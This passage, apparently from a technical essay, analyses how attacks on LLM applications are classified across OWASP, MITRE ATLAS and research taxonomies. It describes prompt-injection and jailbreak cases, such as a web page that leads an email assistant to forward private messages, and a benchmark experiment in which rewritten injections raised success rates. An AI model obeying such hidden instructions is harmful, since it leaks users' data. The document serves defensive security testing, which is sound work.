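Research has been moving away from harmful output. Safety bypass fell from 92% of the distinct attacks in the corpus in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026. System hijacking rose from 5% to 16% over the same period, as more researchers studied models that use tools.

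Iyer and colleagues suggest that the coverage gap may be widening because no benchmark covers the growing categories. Their own audit contradicts this, since it includes InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test those categories. These two benchmarks don't test other means of hijacking and exfiltration, such as a user persuading an assistant to misuse its tools.

They also measured novelty, the share of attack mentions in which a paper presents the attack as its own invention. It fell from 26.9% in late 2023 to 14.7% in late 2024. They describe it as settling at around 18%, but it has risen in every half-year since late 2024 and reached 20.4% in early 2026. Novelty was 34.3% for service disruption and 39.6% for information disclosure, compared with 21.9% for jailbreaking. A fixed set of tests will therefore probably go out of date fastest in the areas that benchmarks cover least.

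### Is an empty cell a gap?

Five cells have no leaves, which could mean that the attack is impossible or that nobody has studied it. Iyer and colleagues say that all five combinations are possible. They attribute three of the empty cells to limits of the corpus and the other two to the difficulty of defeating two defences at once.

For example, a web page that makes an assistant write hate speech needs a jailbreak as well as an injection. Such attacks exist, but they usually add persuasion or obfuscation to the injection. The count is zero because the grid allows only one technique per attack. Since most attacks combine techniques, this rule probably hides combinations in the populated cells too.

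The zeros that the researchers attribute to the corpus also have different explanations. The papers do include image and video attacks that provoke endless output, but the researchers filed them in neighbouring cells. Hijacking an agent by altering its internal signals needs access that few attackers have. The remaining cell, exfiltration by indirect injection, is a natural place for example B and isn't empty in practice, since InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases there by the audit's own count.

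The stronger evidence for gaps is in the 14 cells that have leaves, 98 in total, but aren't covered by any of the six benchmarks. One of these cells is exfiltration by persuasion, where example A belongs if the key is real. Cells that a benchmark covers may also have gaps. HarmBench covers safety bypass by persuasion, for example, but it may not include any requests for a licence key.

### What the percentage measures

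The 25% figure depends on how finely one divides the grid. If Iyer and colleagues had used only the four targets, the benchmarks would have covered three of them, or 75%. Counting leaves instead of cells gives about 80%, because the benchmarks cover the cells with most of the research. Iyer and colleagues reject the leaf count because it measures how much attention an attack has received, and they are right that it would make a neglected threat look small.

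Counting cells in the grid of techniques and intents doesn't measure risk, because it gives every cell the same weight. A company that rents a model through an online service has little to fear from attacks that alter the model's internal signals, since outsiders can't reach them. The same company may pay for every token and could lose a lot of money to an attack like OverThink. The grid is good for listing possible attacks, but each company has to add its own estimates of who could carry out an attack and what it would cost.

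Published success rates show how strong an attack is, but not whether anyone uses it. Iyer and colleagues compare GCG, which succeeded on 69% of a set of harmful requests, with an attack on model internals that succeeded on 96% of the same set and appears in none of the benchmarks.

### One company's database

Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria for including papers. To see how complete the database was, Iyer and colleagues checked the references of an independent survey. Of 26 papers that should have qualified, the corpus had 8. The techniques from the other 18 were all still in the taxonomy, because papers in the corpus mentioned them. This supports the list of leaves, but not the number of papers or attacks under each one.

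The researchers argue that any bias in the database would strengthen their case, because if it favours well-known subjects, the neglected ones must be even more neglected than they appear. That only follows if the bias runs in that direction. A collection centred on jailbreaks and prompt injection could have missed work on service disruption that appeared elsewhere, which would make that row look more neglected than it is.

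The same doubt applies to the trend over time. The corpus has 3 papers with attacks from early 2023 and 259 from early 2026. If Promptfoo started collecting papers on agents more actively, that would explain part of the growth in hijacking.

The audit is more reliable, because the researchers placed the benchmarks by hand and didn't rely on the counts. Its main weakness is the choice of benchmarks. Placing the leaves was harder, and two experts who independently placed a sample of them chose the same cell for 86.1%.

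### Adding more axes

Two axes may be too few for indirect injection, because almost all of it falls in one column. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes each injection by nine questions, each with two possible answers. The questions include whether the text is visible to the user, whether it takes effect only under some condition, whether it is meant to change the agent's memory, and whether it concerns the same subject as the user's task. Some answers depend on the user and the system, so the same hidden text can get different labels in different applications.

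Nine such questions give 2^9 = 512 combinations, too many for most benchmarks to cover. Chang and colleagues therefore looked at the questions two at a time. Each of the 36 pairs has four possible answers, which gives 144 combinations. Nine benchmarks together missed 19 of them (13.2%). Most of the gaps were among the less common properties, where 15 of 36 combinations were missing. Larger collections did not reliably cover more. LLMail-Inject, for example, has 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant, all built around four scenarios.

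To test whether filling a gap makes a difference, they took 40 AgentDojo cases that GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted every time and had a language model rewrite each one so that the attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic, and changed the content of the agent's work but not its choice of actions. The success rate rose from 0% to 17.5% (7 of 40). The original score was accurate for the benchmark's own attacks, but it overstated how well the model resists attacks in general.

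The experiment is small and changed three properties at once, so it can't show which one mattered. *On Task, Off Track* suggests that staying on the user's topic mattered. On AgentDojo, attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on the first try at most 2.2% of the time against any of seven models, while attacks that steered the user's own task to an incorrect result succeeded between 3.4% and 16.4% of the time.

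A team doesn't need to test every combination, because its own system rules some of them out. An attack can't make a lasting change to the memory of an email assistant that keeps none between sessions, so its testers can drop that question. This cuts the 512 combinations to 256. If the testers take the other eight questions two at a time, they have 112 pairs of answers to check.

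## Can one scheme be translated into another?

A company often needs the same findings classified under several schemes. Its engineers may work from techniques, its security team from ATLAS and its auditor from OWASP's list. People publish crosswalks, tables that link the categories of one scheme to those of another, so that a tester can label a finding once and look up its other labels. The lookup usually gives several candidates, and sometimes a wrong one.

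### The two examples in three schemes

The table below classifies both examples using OWASP's 2026 list, ATLAS and the technique taxonomy of Damianakis and Psounis. The labels for example A are based on the assumption that the chatbot read the licence key from a customer database.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2026 | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02), Excessive Agency (LLM03) |
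| ATLAS | Jailbreak (AML.T0054), direct prompt injection (under AML.T0051) | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), probably prompt obfuscation (AML.T0068) for the hidden text |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Scenario framing, instruction manipulation | Instruction manipulation |

The mapping between schemes is many-to-many. LLM01 applies to both attacks, but it appears alongside a jailbreak label in A and an indirect injection label in B. The ATLAS label for indirect injection appears alongside three OWASP entries in B, and instruction manipulation appears alongside every OWASP and ATLAS label in the table.

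More careful mapping would not remove the ambiguity, because the labels leave out facts that the translation needs. If the company takes away the assistant's permission to send mail and the same web page attacks it again, the ATLAS label for the injection stays the same. LLM03 no longer applies, and neither does LLM02, since nothing leaks. Working out the OWASP labels from the ATLAS label therefore requires knowing what the assistant was allowed to do.

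Translating from a detailed scheme into a broad one merges findings. If a team converts its ATLAS labels for jailbreaks and indirect injections into LLM01, a reader who has only the converted report can't tell the two apart.

Crosswalks that cover more schemes have the same problem. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, by mr-akuma, links one domain, prompt and input manipulation, to two entries in OWASP's 2025 list, one in its agentic list, two ATLAS techniques, one ATT&CK technique and two functions of NIST's AI risk management framework.

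### Kinds of link

A bare link in a crosswalk means only that two categories are related. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for making links more informative. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but other people can use it to compare any two sources. One of their styles of mapping borrows its links from set theory. If we treat each category as the set of findings that fit it, the links between attack categories are:

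- Equal: the two categories contain the same findings. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, for example, has the same scope in OWASP's 2025 and 2026 editions.
- Narrower (a subset): everything in the first category is also in the second, which contains more. Indirect prompt injection in ATLAS is narrower than LLM01, which also includes direct injection.
- Broader (a superset): the same link read from the other end, so LLM01 is broader than indirect injection.
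- Overlapping: some findings fit both categories, but each also has findings of its own. Example A is both a jailbreak and a disclosure of private data, but a jailbreak that produces a weapon recipe discloses nothing private, and a badly protected log can leak data without any jailbreak.
- No relationship: no finding fits both.

Treating categories as sets of findings is a choice. LLM03 is a weakness and an ATLAS technique is a method, so they overlap only because one finding can involve both. Scarfone and colleagues advise people mapping one scheme to another to write down such assumptions before they start, including who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of concept it compares and how complete it will be.

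They also ask mappers to state whether they compared two categories by wording, by meaning or by the results of putting them into practice, because the basis of comparison can change the link. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks have almost the same requirement for managing identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements overlap when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

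Similar names can also make unrelated categories look equivalent. In the taxonomy of Giarrusso and colleagues, data poisoning happens only within a conversation, unlike in the OWASP entry of nearly the same name, but someone matching the two schemes by keyword would probably treat the categories as equal. mr-akuma uses keywords to derive technique labels for narrower entries, so those labels are worth checking against the definitions.

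Scarfone and colleagues recommend set links mainly for largely similar sources with few overlapping pairs, because "overlapping" doesn't explain what two categories share. The method is therefore less helpful for attack schemes, which often sort attacks by different questions and so overlap a lot. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend writing down the reason for each link, which would help more. For instance, a note that a jailbreak falls under LLM02 when it extracts stored private data would show the tester which fact to check.

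### OWASP's appendix and its open crosswalk

OWASP publishes two large mappings of its own. One is an appendix to the 2026 Top 10, which replaced the links that the previous edition placed under each entry. It maps the ten risks to nine frameworks, which Invicti names:

- ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE (a catalogue of software weaknesses), all from MITRE
- NIST's AI risk management framework and its companion document NIST AI 600-1
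- OWASP's agentic list, its list of data security risks and its scoring system for AI vulnerabilities
- the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group

The appendix gives the version of each framework, so a later change to ATLAS won't silently change what a link refers to.

The other is a broader open-source project. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities from three lists: the LLM Top 10, the agentic Top 10 and 21 data security risks. That version also came as a software package, so programs could look up the links.

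Much of this crosswalk links risks to controls, meaning countermeasures or legal duties. "Narrower" and "broader" make little sense for such pairs, since a countermeasure isn't a kind of attack. Scarfone and colleagues define a separate set of links for them, in which one item supports another as an example of how to achieve it, an integral part of it or a prerequisite for it.

In example B, the company could limit excessive agency by asking the user to approve each message or by removing the assistant's permission to send mail. Before doing either, it would need to know which tools the assistant can use. If a crosswalk linked all three measures to LLM03 without explanation, a reader couldn't tell which were alternatives and which were necessary.

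The direction of a mapping also matters, because a developer might start from a risk and look for controls, while an auditor might start from a control and look for the risks it reduces. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a two-way mapping between the agentic list and AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI. Scarfone and colleagues report that checking a mapping in the other direction sometimes uncovers missed links, so doing this may help even when only one direction is needed.

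### How two correct links can make a false one

Using OWASP's lists as a common reference saves a lot of work. Linking 25 frameworks directly to one another would take 300 crosswalks (25 × 24 / 2), whereas linking each to a common list takes 25. But anyone who goes from one framework to another through the list is chaining two mappings, which can fail even if both are correct:

1. Direct prompt injection in NIST's taxonomy is narrower than OWASP's LLM01, so a crosswalk links them.
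2. LLM01 is broader than indirect prompt injection in ATLAS, so a second crosswalk links those.
3. A program that follows both links reports that NIST's direct injection corresponds to indirect injection in ATLAS.

The last link is false because the two kinds of injection arrive by different routes. If a tester had labelled example A as a direct injection, the chain would relabel it as an attack through a document or web page. An engineer relying on the new label might then filter web pages, although the attack came through the chat window.

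Recording the kind of link lets a program catch this error. Suppose category X shares some findings with Y, and Y shares some with Z. If all of Y lies inside X or inside Z, then X and Z must share some findings. If neither contains Y, X and Z may share none. In the example, Y is LLM01, which is broader than both of its neighbours, so the program should stop and ask a person. This will happen often when the middle scheme is a list of ten broad risks.

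The two mappings may also have different purposes. One author may link a risk to a control as further reading, while another links that control to a law because the law requires it. Combining the two links could make the law appear to require something that it only touches on. Scarfone and colleagues warn that A may not support B in the same way that B supports C, and tell readers to check the assumptions behind each mapping.

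### Comparing OWASP and ATLAS through case studies

Comparing definitions shows which categories could apply to the same attack. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) examines how well the two catalogues fit recorded attacks by checking 52 ATLAS case studies against OWASP's Top 10. The researchers used directed content analysis, starting with existing categories and looking for them in the material, whereas Inie and colleagues built their categories from interviews.

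Ogbanufe and Agrawal describe the alignment as "substantial but uneven" and identify three kinds of gap:

- ATLAS underrepresents some of OWASP's categories.
- Some vulnerabilities are specific to a modality, meaning a kind of data such as text, images or sound.
- OWASP's list doesn't capture what attackers do to prepare.

The third gap exists because OWASP's list is meant to cover risks to applications. When the attacker in example B sets up the web page, nothing has happened to the application yet, so a crosswalk could only mark this step as having no counterpart in the list.

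The first gap may partly reflect which events MITRE collects. ATLAS records attacks, so failures without an attacker, such as most misinformation, would rarely become case studies.

The modality gap may be smaller now, because the study predates OWASP's August 2026 edition. Respan reports that the prompt injection entry in that edition covers instructions hidden in images and audio.

Coding cases could also make overlapping links more useful. If researchers published how many indirect injections in the case studies also disclosed private data, a tester could estimate how often LLM02 occurs alongside that technique. The figure would describe MITRE's collection better than attacks in general, because MITRE doesn't choose its cases at random.

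### Who checks the links?

Mistakes in a crosswalk can mislead companies about the law as well as attacks. OWASP's *Security Policy* for the open crosswalk therefore counts incorrect mappings as security issues, along with references to nonexistent sources and guidance that misleads organisations into thinking they comply. The maintainers promise a correction or a public notice within 30 days of confirming an error.

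This relies on someone noticing the error. The project also has a validation program that checks sections, links and counts, according to Guilherme Junior, but passing those checks doesn't show that a control reduces a risk. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a representative sample early, to limit individual bias and inconsistent mapping.

Medical coding has a stricter procedure for translating between schemes. SNOMED International's *Validation and review* describes a method in which two or more people map each code independently. They accept a result only if they chose exactly the same targets and the same kinds of link. Otherwise they settle the difference in a workshop or ask an adjudicator. Reviewers, preferably people who did not write the map, then check every row.

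The same procedure would take a lot of work for OWASP's crosswalk. Its 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make 1,275 pairs, and a single framework may contain hundreds of controls. A reasonable compromise would be to double-map the links with legal consequences, such as those to the EU's AI Act, and only a sample of the rest.

### Does "mapped to a framework" mean tested?

A crosswalk relates documents to one another, so even a perfect one doesn't show that anyone attacked a system. The earlier version of OWASP's project had 67 mapping files but only 25 sets of tests that a user could run. Guilherme Junior offers a web page where a company can score its coverage in 60 seconds by selecting the frameworks it implements. Unless the company also uploads test results, the score only shows which risks those frameworks address on paper.

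Tests with several labels can also make coverage look wider than it is. The project's crosswalk for LAAF, a tool that tests agents in six stages, gives the injection stage three labels: prompt injection, agent goal hijack and a data security risk. All three may be right, but counting labels makes one group of tests look like coverage of three areas.

A team can also cover a category and still miss important attacks within it. If it tests a chatbot only with role-play prompts, it can truthfully map those tests to LLM01, but it has tested attacks like A and none like B, although both belong to that entry.

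Security vendors make coverage claims of this kind when they sell their products. Gray Swan's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026) uses an ATLAS release from October 2025 and claims "direct" coverage, which it defines as automated and ready for production use:

| What Gray Swan counts | Claimed coverage |
|---|---|
| Tactics | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| "Key techniques" | 83% |
| New techniques for AI agents | 6 of 14 (43%) |

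The high figure for tactics is the least informative, because one tactic can contain many techniques and a product might handle only some of them. The figure for key techniques depends on which ones the company considers key. The last figure is probably the most useful to a buyer with an email assistant, and Gray Swan deserves credit for including it. None of the three figures measures how often the products find or stop an attack.

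Buyers have trouble judging such claims. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many can't tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or just runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP has published a guide to help buyers evaluate vendors, which includes warning signs of superficial "jailbreak-only" services. A framework label on a report doesn't show which kind of testing the vendor did, since a package of jailbreak prompts can carry accurate OWASP and ATLAS labels.

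More useful evidence would include what the testers attacked, how thoroughly and with how many attempts. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends setting minimum requirements for these in advance and reporting untested categories as findings. It also recommends sending specially written requests to an agent's tools without going through the model. In example B, this would show whether the mail system itself blocks the forwarding of private messages when the assistant has been fooled.

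Respan divides its results into weaknesses it confirmed, attacks that the system withstood, and risks that can't be tested without deeper access than a chat window allows. Respan sells the tests, but this division would be useful in any vendor's report. A buyer can't tell which of the three results applies from a coverage map that records only a link to LLM01.

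## What happens to the categories when the field changes?

A crosswalk between schemes can become wrong even if nobody edits it, because the schemes keep changing. OWASP has published three editions of its list for language model applications since 2023, and MITRE releases new ATLAS data several times a year. A label that a tester recorded in 2024 may mean something different today.

### One number with four meanings

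Respan traced each OWASP entry through the three editions. OWASP's *Top 10 for LLMs and Gen AI Apps 2023-24* and *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* have the same names and numbers for the first two. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
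| LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM03 Supply Chain | LLM04 Supply Chain |
| LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM04 Model Denial of Service | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM10 Model Theft | Merged into LLM10 | Merged into LLM06 |
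| LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 Misinformation |
| None | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
| None | LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |
| LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | Split between LLM06 and LLM03 | Split between LLM03 and LLM04 |

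LLM06 has meant sensitive information disclosure, then excessive agency, then unbounded consumption. In a July 2023 draft, before the first final list, OWASP (2023) used it for Permission Issues, a lack of authorisation checks between plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other services).

Example B, in which a web page makes an email assistant forward private messages, gets different labels in each edition, which can be confusing. Its labels are LLM01, LLM06 and LLM08 under the 2023 list, LLM01, LLM02 and LLM06 under the 2025 list, and now LLM01, LLM02 and LLM03. LLM06 is correct in both the 2023 and 2025 lists, but it refers to the leak in 2023 and to the assistant's permissions in 2025.

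Suppose a company runs the same tests under every edition and always gets 12 findings of leaked data, 5 of excessive agency and 2 of runaway costs. A chart of "LLM06 findings" would fall from 12 to 5 to 2, even though the company's software had not changed.

### How each kind of change affects old results

Renumbering is the easiest change to deal with. OWASP renumbered eight of its ten entries in 2026, but each old number maps to one new number. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses moved from LLM08 to LLM09 with the same scope, so a program can convert every old finding about it and continue the trend line, as long as the old report names its edition.

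OWASP's numbers are also ranks, so an entry can fall even when the risk it describes has grown. The 2026 edition moved Improper Output Handling from fifth to tenth, but also widened the entry to include character sequences that can control a terminal and programs that automatically fetch links from a model's output. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, calls the fall "a relative move on a crowded list".

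Renaming a category is harmless if its scope stays the same. When OWASP shortened "Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" to "Supply Chain" in 2025, the change affected only people searching old reports for the full phrase. But the scope also changed when OWASP replaced Overreliance with Misinformation that year and kept the number LLM09. Overreliance concerned people and systems that trust a model without oversight, while Misinformation concerns the false output itself. An LLM09 test from 2023 might have checked whether staff reviewed the model's answers, while one from 2025 might have checked whether the answers were true, so the two sets of results shouldn't be combined.

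When a category is widened, old findings remain valid but old passes become unreliable. In 2026, System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure. The entry now also covers other material that the application gives the model without showing it to the user, such as tool descriptions and retrieved company policies. A chatbot that leaked its system prompt in 2025 would still fail, but one that passed may never have been tested for whether it reveals its tool descriptions. If the company adds such tests, its count of findings may rise even though the chatbot is no worse.

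Some categories widen without changing their names. Prompt Injection has kept its name and number in all three OWASP editions, but the 2023 definition required an attacker who manipulates the model through crafted input. Since the 2025 edition, a user's prompt has counted if it alters the model's behaviour in an unintended way. An innocent question that accidentally makes a chatbot misbehave could therefore count now but not in 2023. OWASP (2023) also treated "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, so old reports may use the two terms interchangeably.

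Merging categories loses detail, just as translating into a broader scheme does. OWASP folded Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption, which, as SC Media explains, includes copying a model by sending it carefully chosen queries. A program can move an old finding of that kind to the new entry but can't reverse the move. The 2023 entry covered any unauthorised copying of a model, but the new one seems to leave out the theft of a model file from a badly protected server, because that doesn't involve consuming anything.

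Removing an entry and dividing its contents takes the most work. OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design in 2025, and Respan directs findings filed under it to Excessive Agency if they concern what a plugin is allowed to do, and to Supply Chain if they concern where it came from. Someone has to read each finding to decide. Some may fit neither, since the 2023 entry also covered plugins that accept unsafe input. If that input came from the model, the finding probably belongs under Improper Output Handling.

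### ATLAS keeps the number and changes the name

MITRE ATLAS identifiers don't indicate rank, so MITRE doesn't need to renumber them. In September 2025, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation but kept the identifier AML.T0053.

The old name reflects the products of its time. MITRE added techniques for generative AI to ATLAS after incidents in 2023, including one in which a flaw let a hostile website take control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation. The current definition, in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, covers an attacker who uses access to an AI agent to invoke its tools, which may include other applications, private data sources and programs that run code. The tool can work as its maker intended, so the attacker need not compromise anything in the ordinary sense.

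Anyone who looks up AML.T0053 from an old report will find the right entry, which is a clear advantage over LLM06. But they will read the new definition and may assume that the old finding involved an agent. The count under this identifier could also rise only because more companies have built agents.

MITRE has also changed wording across the catalogue. An older copy of the data at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a tactic called ML Model Access and techniques such as Discover ML Model Family. The tactic is now called AI Model Access (AML.TA0000).

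The data file for the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains several fields that help with tracking changes:

- Each entry has an identifier that people can read, such as AML.T0110, and a UUID, a long string of letters and digits intended to be unique across all databases.
- Each entry has the date MITRE created it and the date MITRE last modified it.
- The whole collection has a release version, 2026.07.
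- A separate format version, 6.0.0, belongs to the layout of the file.

The dates on a catalogue entry don't show what changed. MITRE created AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) on 30 March 2026 and modified it on 31 July, when it also added three sub-techniques for hostile text in a tool's description, hostile code in the tool, and hostile content in the results it returns. Hostile code differs from the other two because it doesn't need to fool the model. A poisoned email tool might secretly copy every message to the attacker while the assistant behaves normally. The AML.T0110 label on a finding from May is still correct, but the finding could belong to any of the three sub-techniques, and only the original record will show which.

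ATLAS entries have no version numbers of their own, so a reader has to compare two releases to tell whether a change corrected a typo or introduced a new definition. The date on the collection is also unreliable. It is 27 May 2026, but the file contains techniques that MITRE created at the end of June and July, so a program that checked only that date would miss them.

Teams may have to relabel tests when MITRE reorganises its catalogue, even though its identifiers are permanent. In February MITRE added the technique Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool. In July it created Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. The agent-tool sub-technique, AML.T0115.002, covers much the same attack as the February technique, so a team that adopted the earlier one now has a second label to consider.

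### How ATT&CK retires a category

ATT&CK, the model for ATLAS, has more precise rules for change. In its release notes for version 19, from April 2026, MITRE distinguishes three ways in which an entry can go out of use:

- If MITRE revokes an entry, another entry replaces it, and the notes name the replacement.
- If MITRE deprecates an entry, it is no longer in use and nothing replaces it.
- If MITRE deletes an entry, it disappears from the data.

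The April release revoked nine techniques for attacks on industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations, and replaced each with a sub-technique of a broader technique. Default Credentials, for example, became Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials. Each revoked entry links to its replacement, so a program can update an old report automatically.

ATT&CK entries also have version numbers. A major change takes an entry from 1.0 to 2.0 and a minor one from 1.0 to 1.1, while correcting a typo doesn't change the number. MITRE publishes the full list of changes in two formats, one for people to read and one for programs. A company can use the program-readable file to find every major change to the techniques its tests cover.

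The largest change in April was MITRE's split of Defense Evasion, one of the tactics for attacks on company networks, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Judging by their names, the first concerns staying hidden and the second concerns damaging the defences. MITRE published its reasons in March and guidance for the transition with the April release.

When a category is split, a pointer from the old label to the new ones can't fully fix old records. If an old report records only that an attacker used Defense Evasion, readers can't tell which of the two new categories applies. If it also records the technique, they can look up where MITRE put that technique. This is a good reason to record the most specific label available, even when the intended reader only wants the broad one.

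The split has not yet carried over to ATLAS, which has its own Defense Evasion tactic. In the July 2026 data, this tactic still links to TA0005, the identifier that Defense Evasion had in ATT&CK, and MITRE last modified it in April 2025. If MITRE divides the ATLAS tactic in the same way, it will have to decide what to do with jailbreaks, which already fit the tactic awkwardly and don't clearly belong in either half.

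MITRE can also bring a category back. In version 20, from October 2026, it restored Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, a deprecated technique for attacks on mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11. Reports from the years between had to use a different label or none. A chart of this technique would show a gap for those years, though attackers may have used the method throughout. Restoring an entry is safe only if nobody has reused its identifier in the meantime.

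### Why the categories keep changing

New kinds of system explain many of the changes. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when OWASP's list began, most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, while agents with memory, tools and file access are now the norm. OWASP (2024) had already expanded Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition for this reason. It also added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses because developers wanted guidance on similarity search, which had become a standard way to supply models with documents.

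MITRE responded to agents by adding techniques, including several it worked on with the security company Zenity in September 2025. One of these, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, covers an attacker getting an agent to send data out through one of its own tools, such as email. This is almost exactly the last step of example B, for which a team testing a month earlier had no specific technique. In October 2026 MITRE also added AI-related techniques to ATT&CK itself, so some attacks may now be listed in both catalogues.

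New evidence also changes the categories. OWASP added System Prompt Leakage in 2025 because many developers had assumed that system prompts were secret until incidents showed otherwise. In 2026 it began using incident records in the ranking.

OWASP's list also changes because it has room for only ten entries. In 2023 its contributors proposed 43 threats and voted the number down to ten. When OWASP added two entries in 2025, it dropped Model Theft and Insecure Plugin Design to make room, so their removal doesn't show that either problem had been solved.

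In 2026 OWASP widened existing entries. It put instructions hidden in images under Prompt Injection, and attacks that strip out a model's safety behaviour during further training under Data and Model Poisoning. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. This kept the ten headings steady, but the document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo, a software security testing company. A single label now covers more kinds of attack, so a shared label is weaker evidence that two findings are similar.

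### A stable list or a current one?

Companies put category numbers into contracts, security questionnaires and test suites, so every change makes work for them. Renumbering eight entries also means checking every crosswalk that uses them. Stable categories make it possible to compare results over time. A regulator who wants to know whether chatbots leak less private data than two years ago needs a category whose meaning hasn't changed since then.

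A fixed list of categories can miss new problems, because testers tend to look for what is on the list. If OWASP had frozen its 2023 edition, a team following it today would have an entry for badly designed plugins but none for flaws in similarity search or for leaked system prompts. The team could report full coverage and a smooth trend line every year while missing problems that matter more each year.

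The case for keeping the content current is stronger, because a comparison over time is of little use if it leaves out the attacks that people now face. But this doesn't justify reusing the numbers. OWASP uses one number both to identify a risk and to rank it, and only the rank needs to change. MITRE separates the two in its yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. The order changes, but each weakness keeps its permanent number from the CWE catalogue.

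OWASP could do the same, but "LLM01" is easy to remember because it is the top risk, and a list of ten with numbers like 3, 11 and 14 would look odd. These may be reasonable objections for a document that aims to raise awareness, but they are less persuasive for one that auditors use as a baseline.

The catalogues also change at different rates. OWASP left the 2025 edition in place for almost 21 months and then changed most of it at once, so a company could do all its relabelling in one project. ATLAS changes a little at a time, which adds new attacks sooner but means that two teams that both claim to use ATLAS may be working from different lists. Coverage figures also go out of date. The 13 ATLAS tactics that Gray Swan claimed to cover were 93% of the total in October 2025, but would be 81% of the 16 in the July 2026 release.

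### Keeping old results readable

The easiest precaution is to write the edition next to every label. Since 2025 OWASP has put the year into its labels, as in LLM06:2025, but people often leave it out. Adding the name as well, as in "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency", lets a reader notice if the number is wrong. The year should be that of the edition, not the report, since a test in early 2026 would have used the 2025 list.

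The year alone does not always identify a catalogue's version. In OWASP's draft of July 2023, the entry for Training Data Poisoning is LLM03, but its text calls the same risk "LLM10:2023 - Training Data Poisoning" and uses LLM03:2023 for a different one. These numbers are presumably left over from an earlier draft that year. ATT&CK version 19 had three point releases, 19.0 to 19.2, so its users should cite the point release. For ATLAS, citing 2026.07 is enough.

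Publishers can help by never reusing an identifier and by issuing a table of changes with each edition. The table should give the kind of change as well as the old and new labels, because that determines what a program can do with old findings:

| Old label | New label | Kind of change | What to do with old findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Renumbered | Convert automatically |
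| OWASP LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | Widened and renamed | Convert failures automatically, but test again before reporting a pass |
| OWASP LLM10:2023 Model Theft | LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | Merged | Convert if the attacker copied the model through queries, otherwise review |
| OWASP LLM07:2023 Insecure Plugin Design | LLM06:2025, LLM03:2025 or possibly LLM05:2025 | Removed and divided | Review each one |
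| ATLAS AML.T0053 LLM Plugin Compromise | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Renamed and widened | Keep the identifier and note the old name |
| ATT&CK Default Credentials | Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials | Revoked | Follow the pointer |
| ATT&CK Defense Evasion | Stealth or Defense Impairment | Split | Look up the technique, if the report gives one |

A company that wants a trend line should relabel its old results under one edition and keep the original labels beside the new ones, so that readers can still match the results to the original report. The hypothetical company with 12, 5 and 2 findings would then correctly see three flat lines. Relabelling results from a category that OWASP or MITRE has split requires the prompts, the responses and a log of what the system did, so a company should keep these for as long as it expects to make comparisons.

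Relabelling old results can't make up for tests that nobody ran. If a company began testing for leaked tool descriptions in September 2026, its chart should show that part of Hidden Context Exposure as starting then, because a zero for 2025 would look as if the company had tested for leaks and found none.

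## How can test software report by category without building the categories into its code?

Relabelling old results is much easier if the test software stored them by test rather than by category. Suppose a team keeps its tests in folders named after the entries on OWASP's 2025 list, and names one of its tests for excessive agency LLM06-003. In the 2026 edition that risk is LLM03. The team must either rename the test, which breaks every script and old report that mentions it, or keep a name that now suggests a test for runaway costs. Even before the list changes, a test that fits three OWASP entries is a problem because it can only go in one folder.

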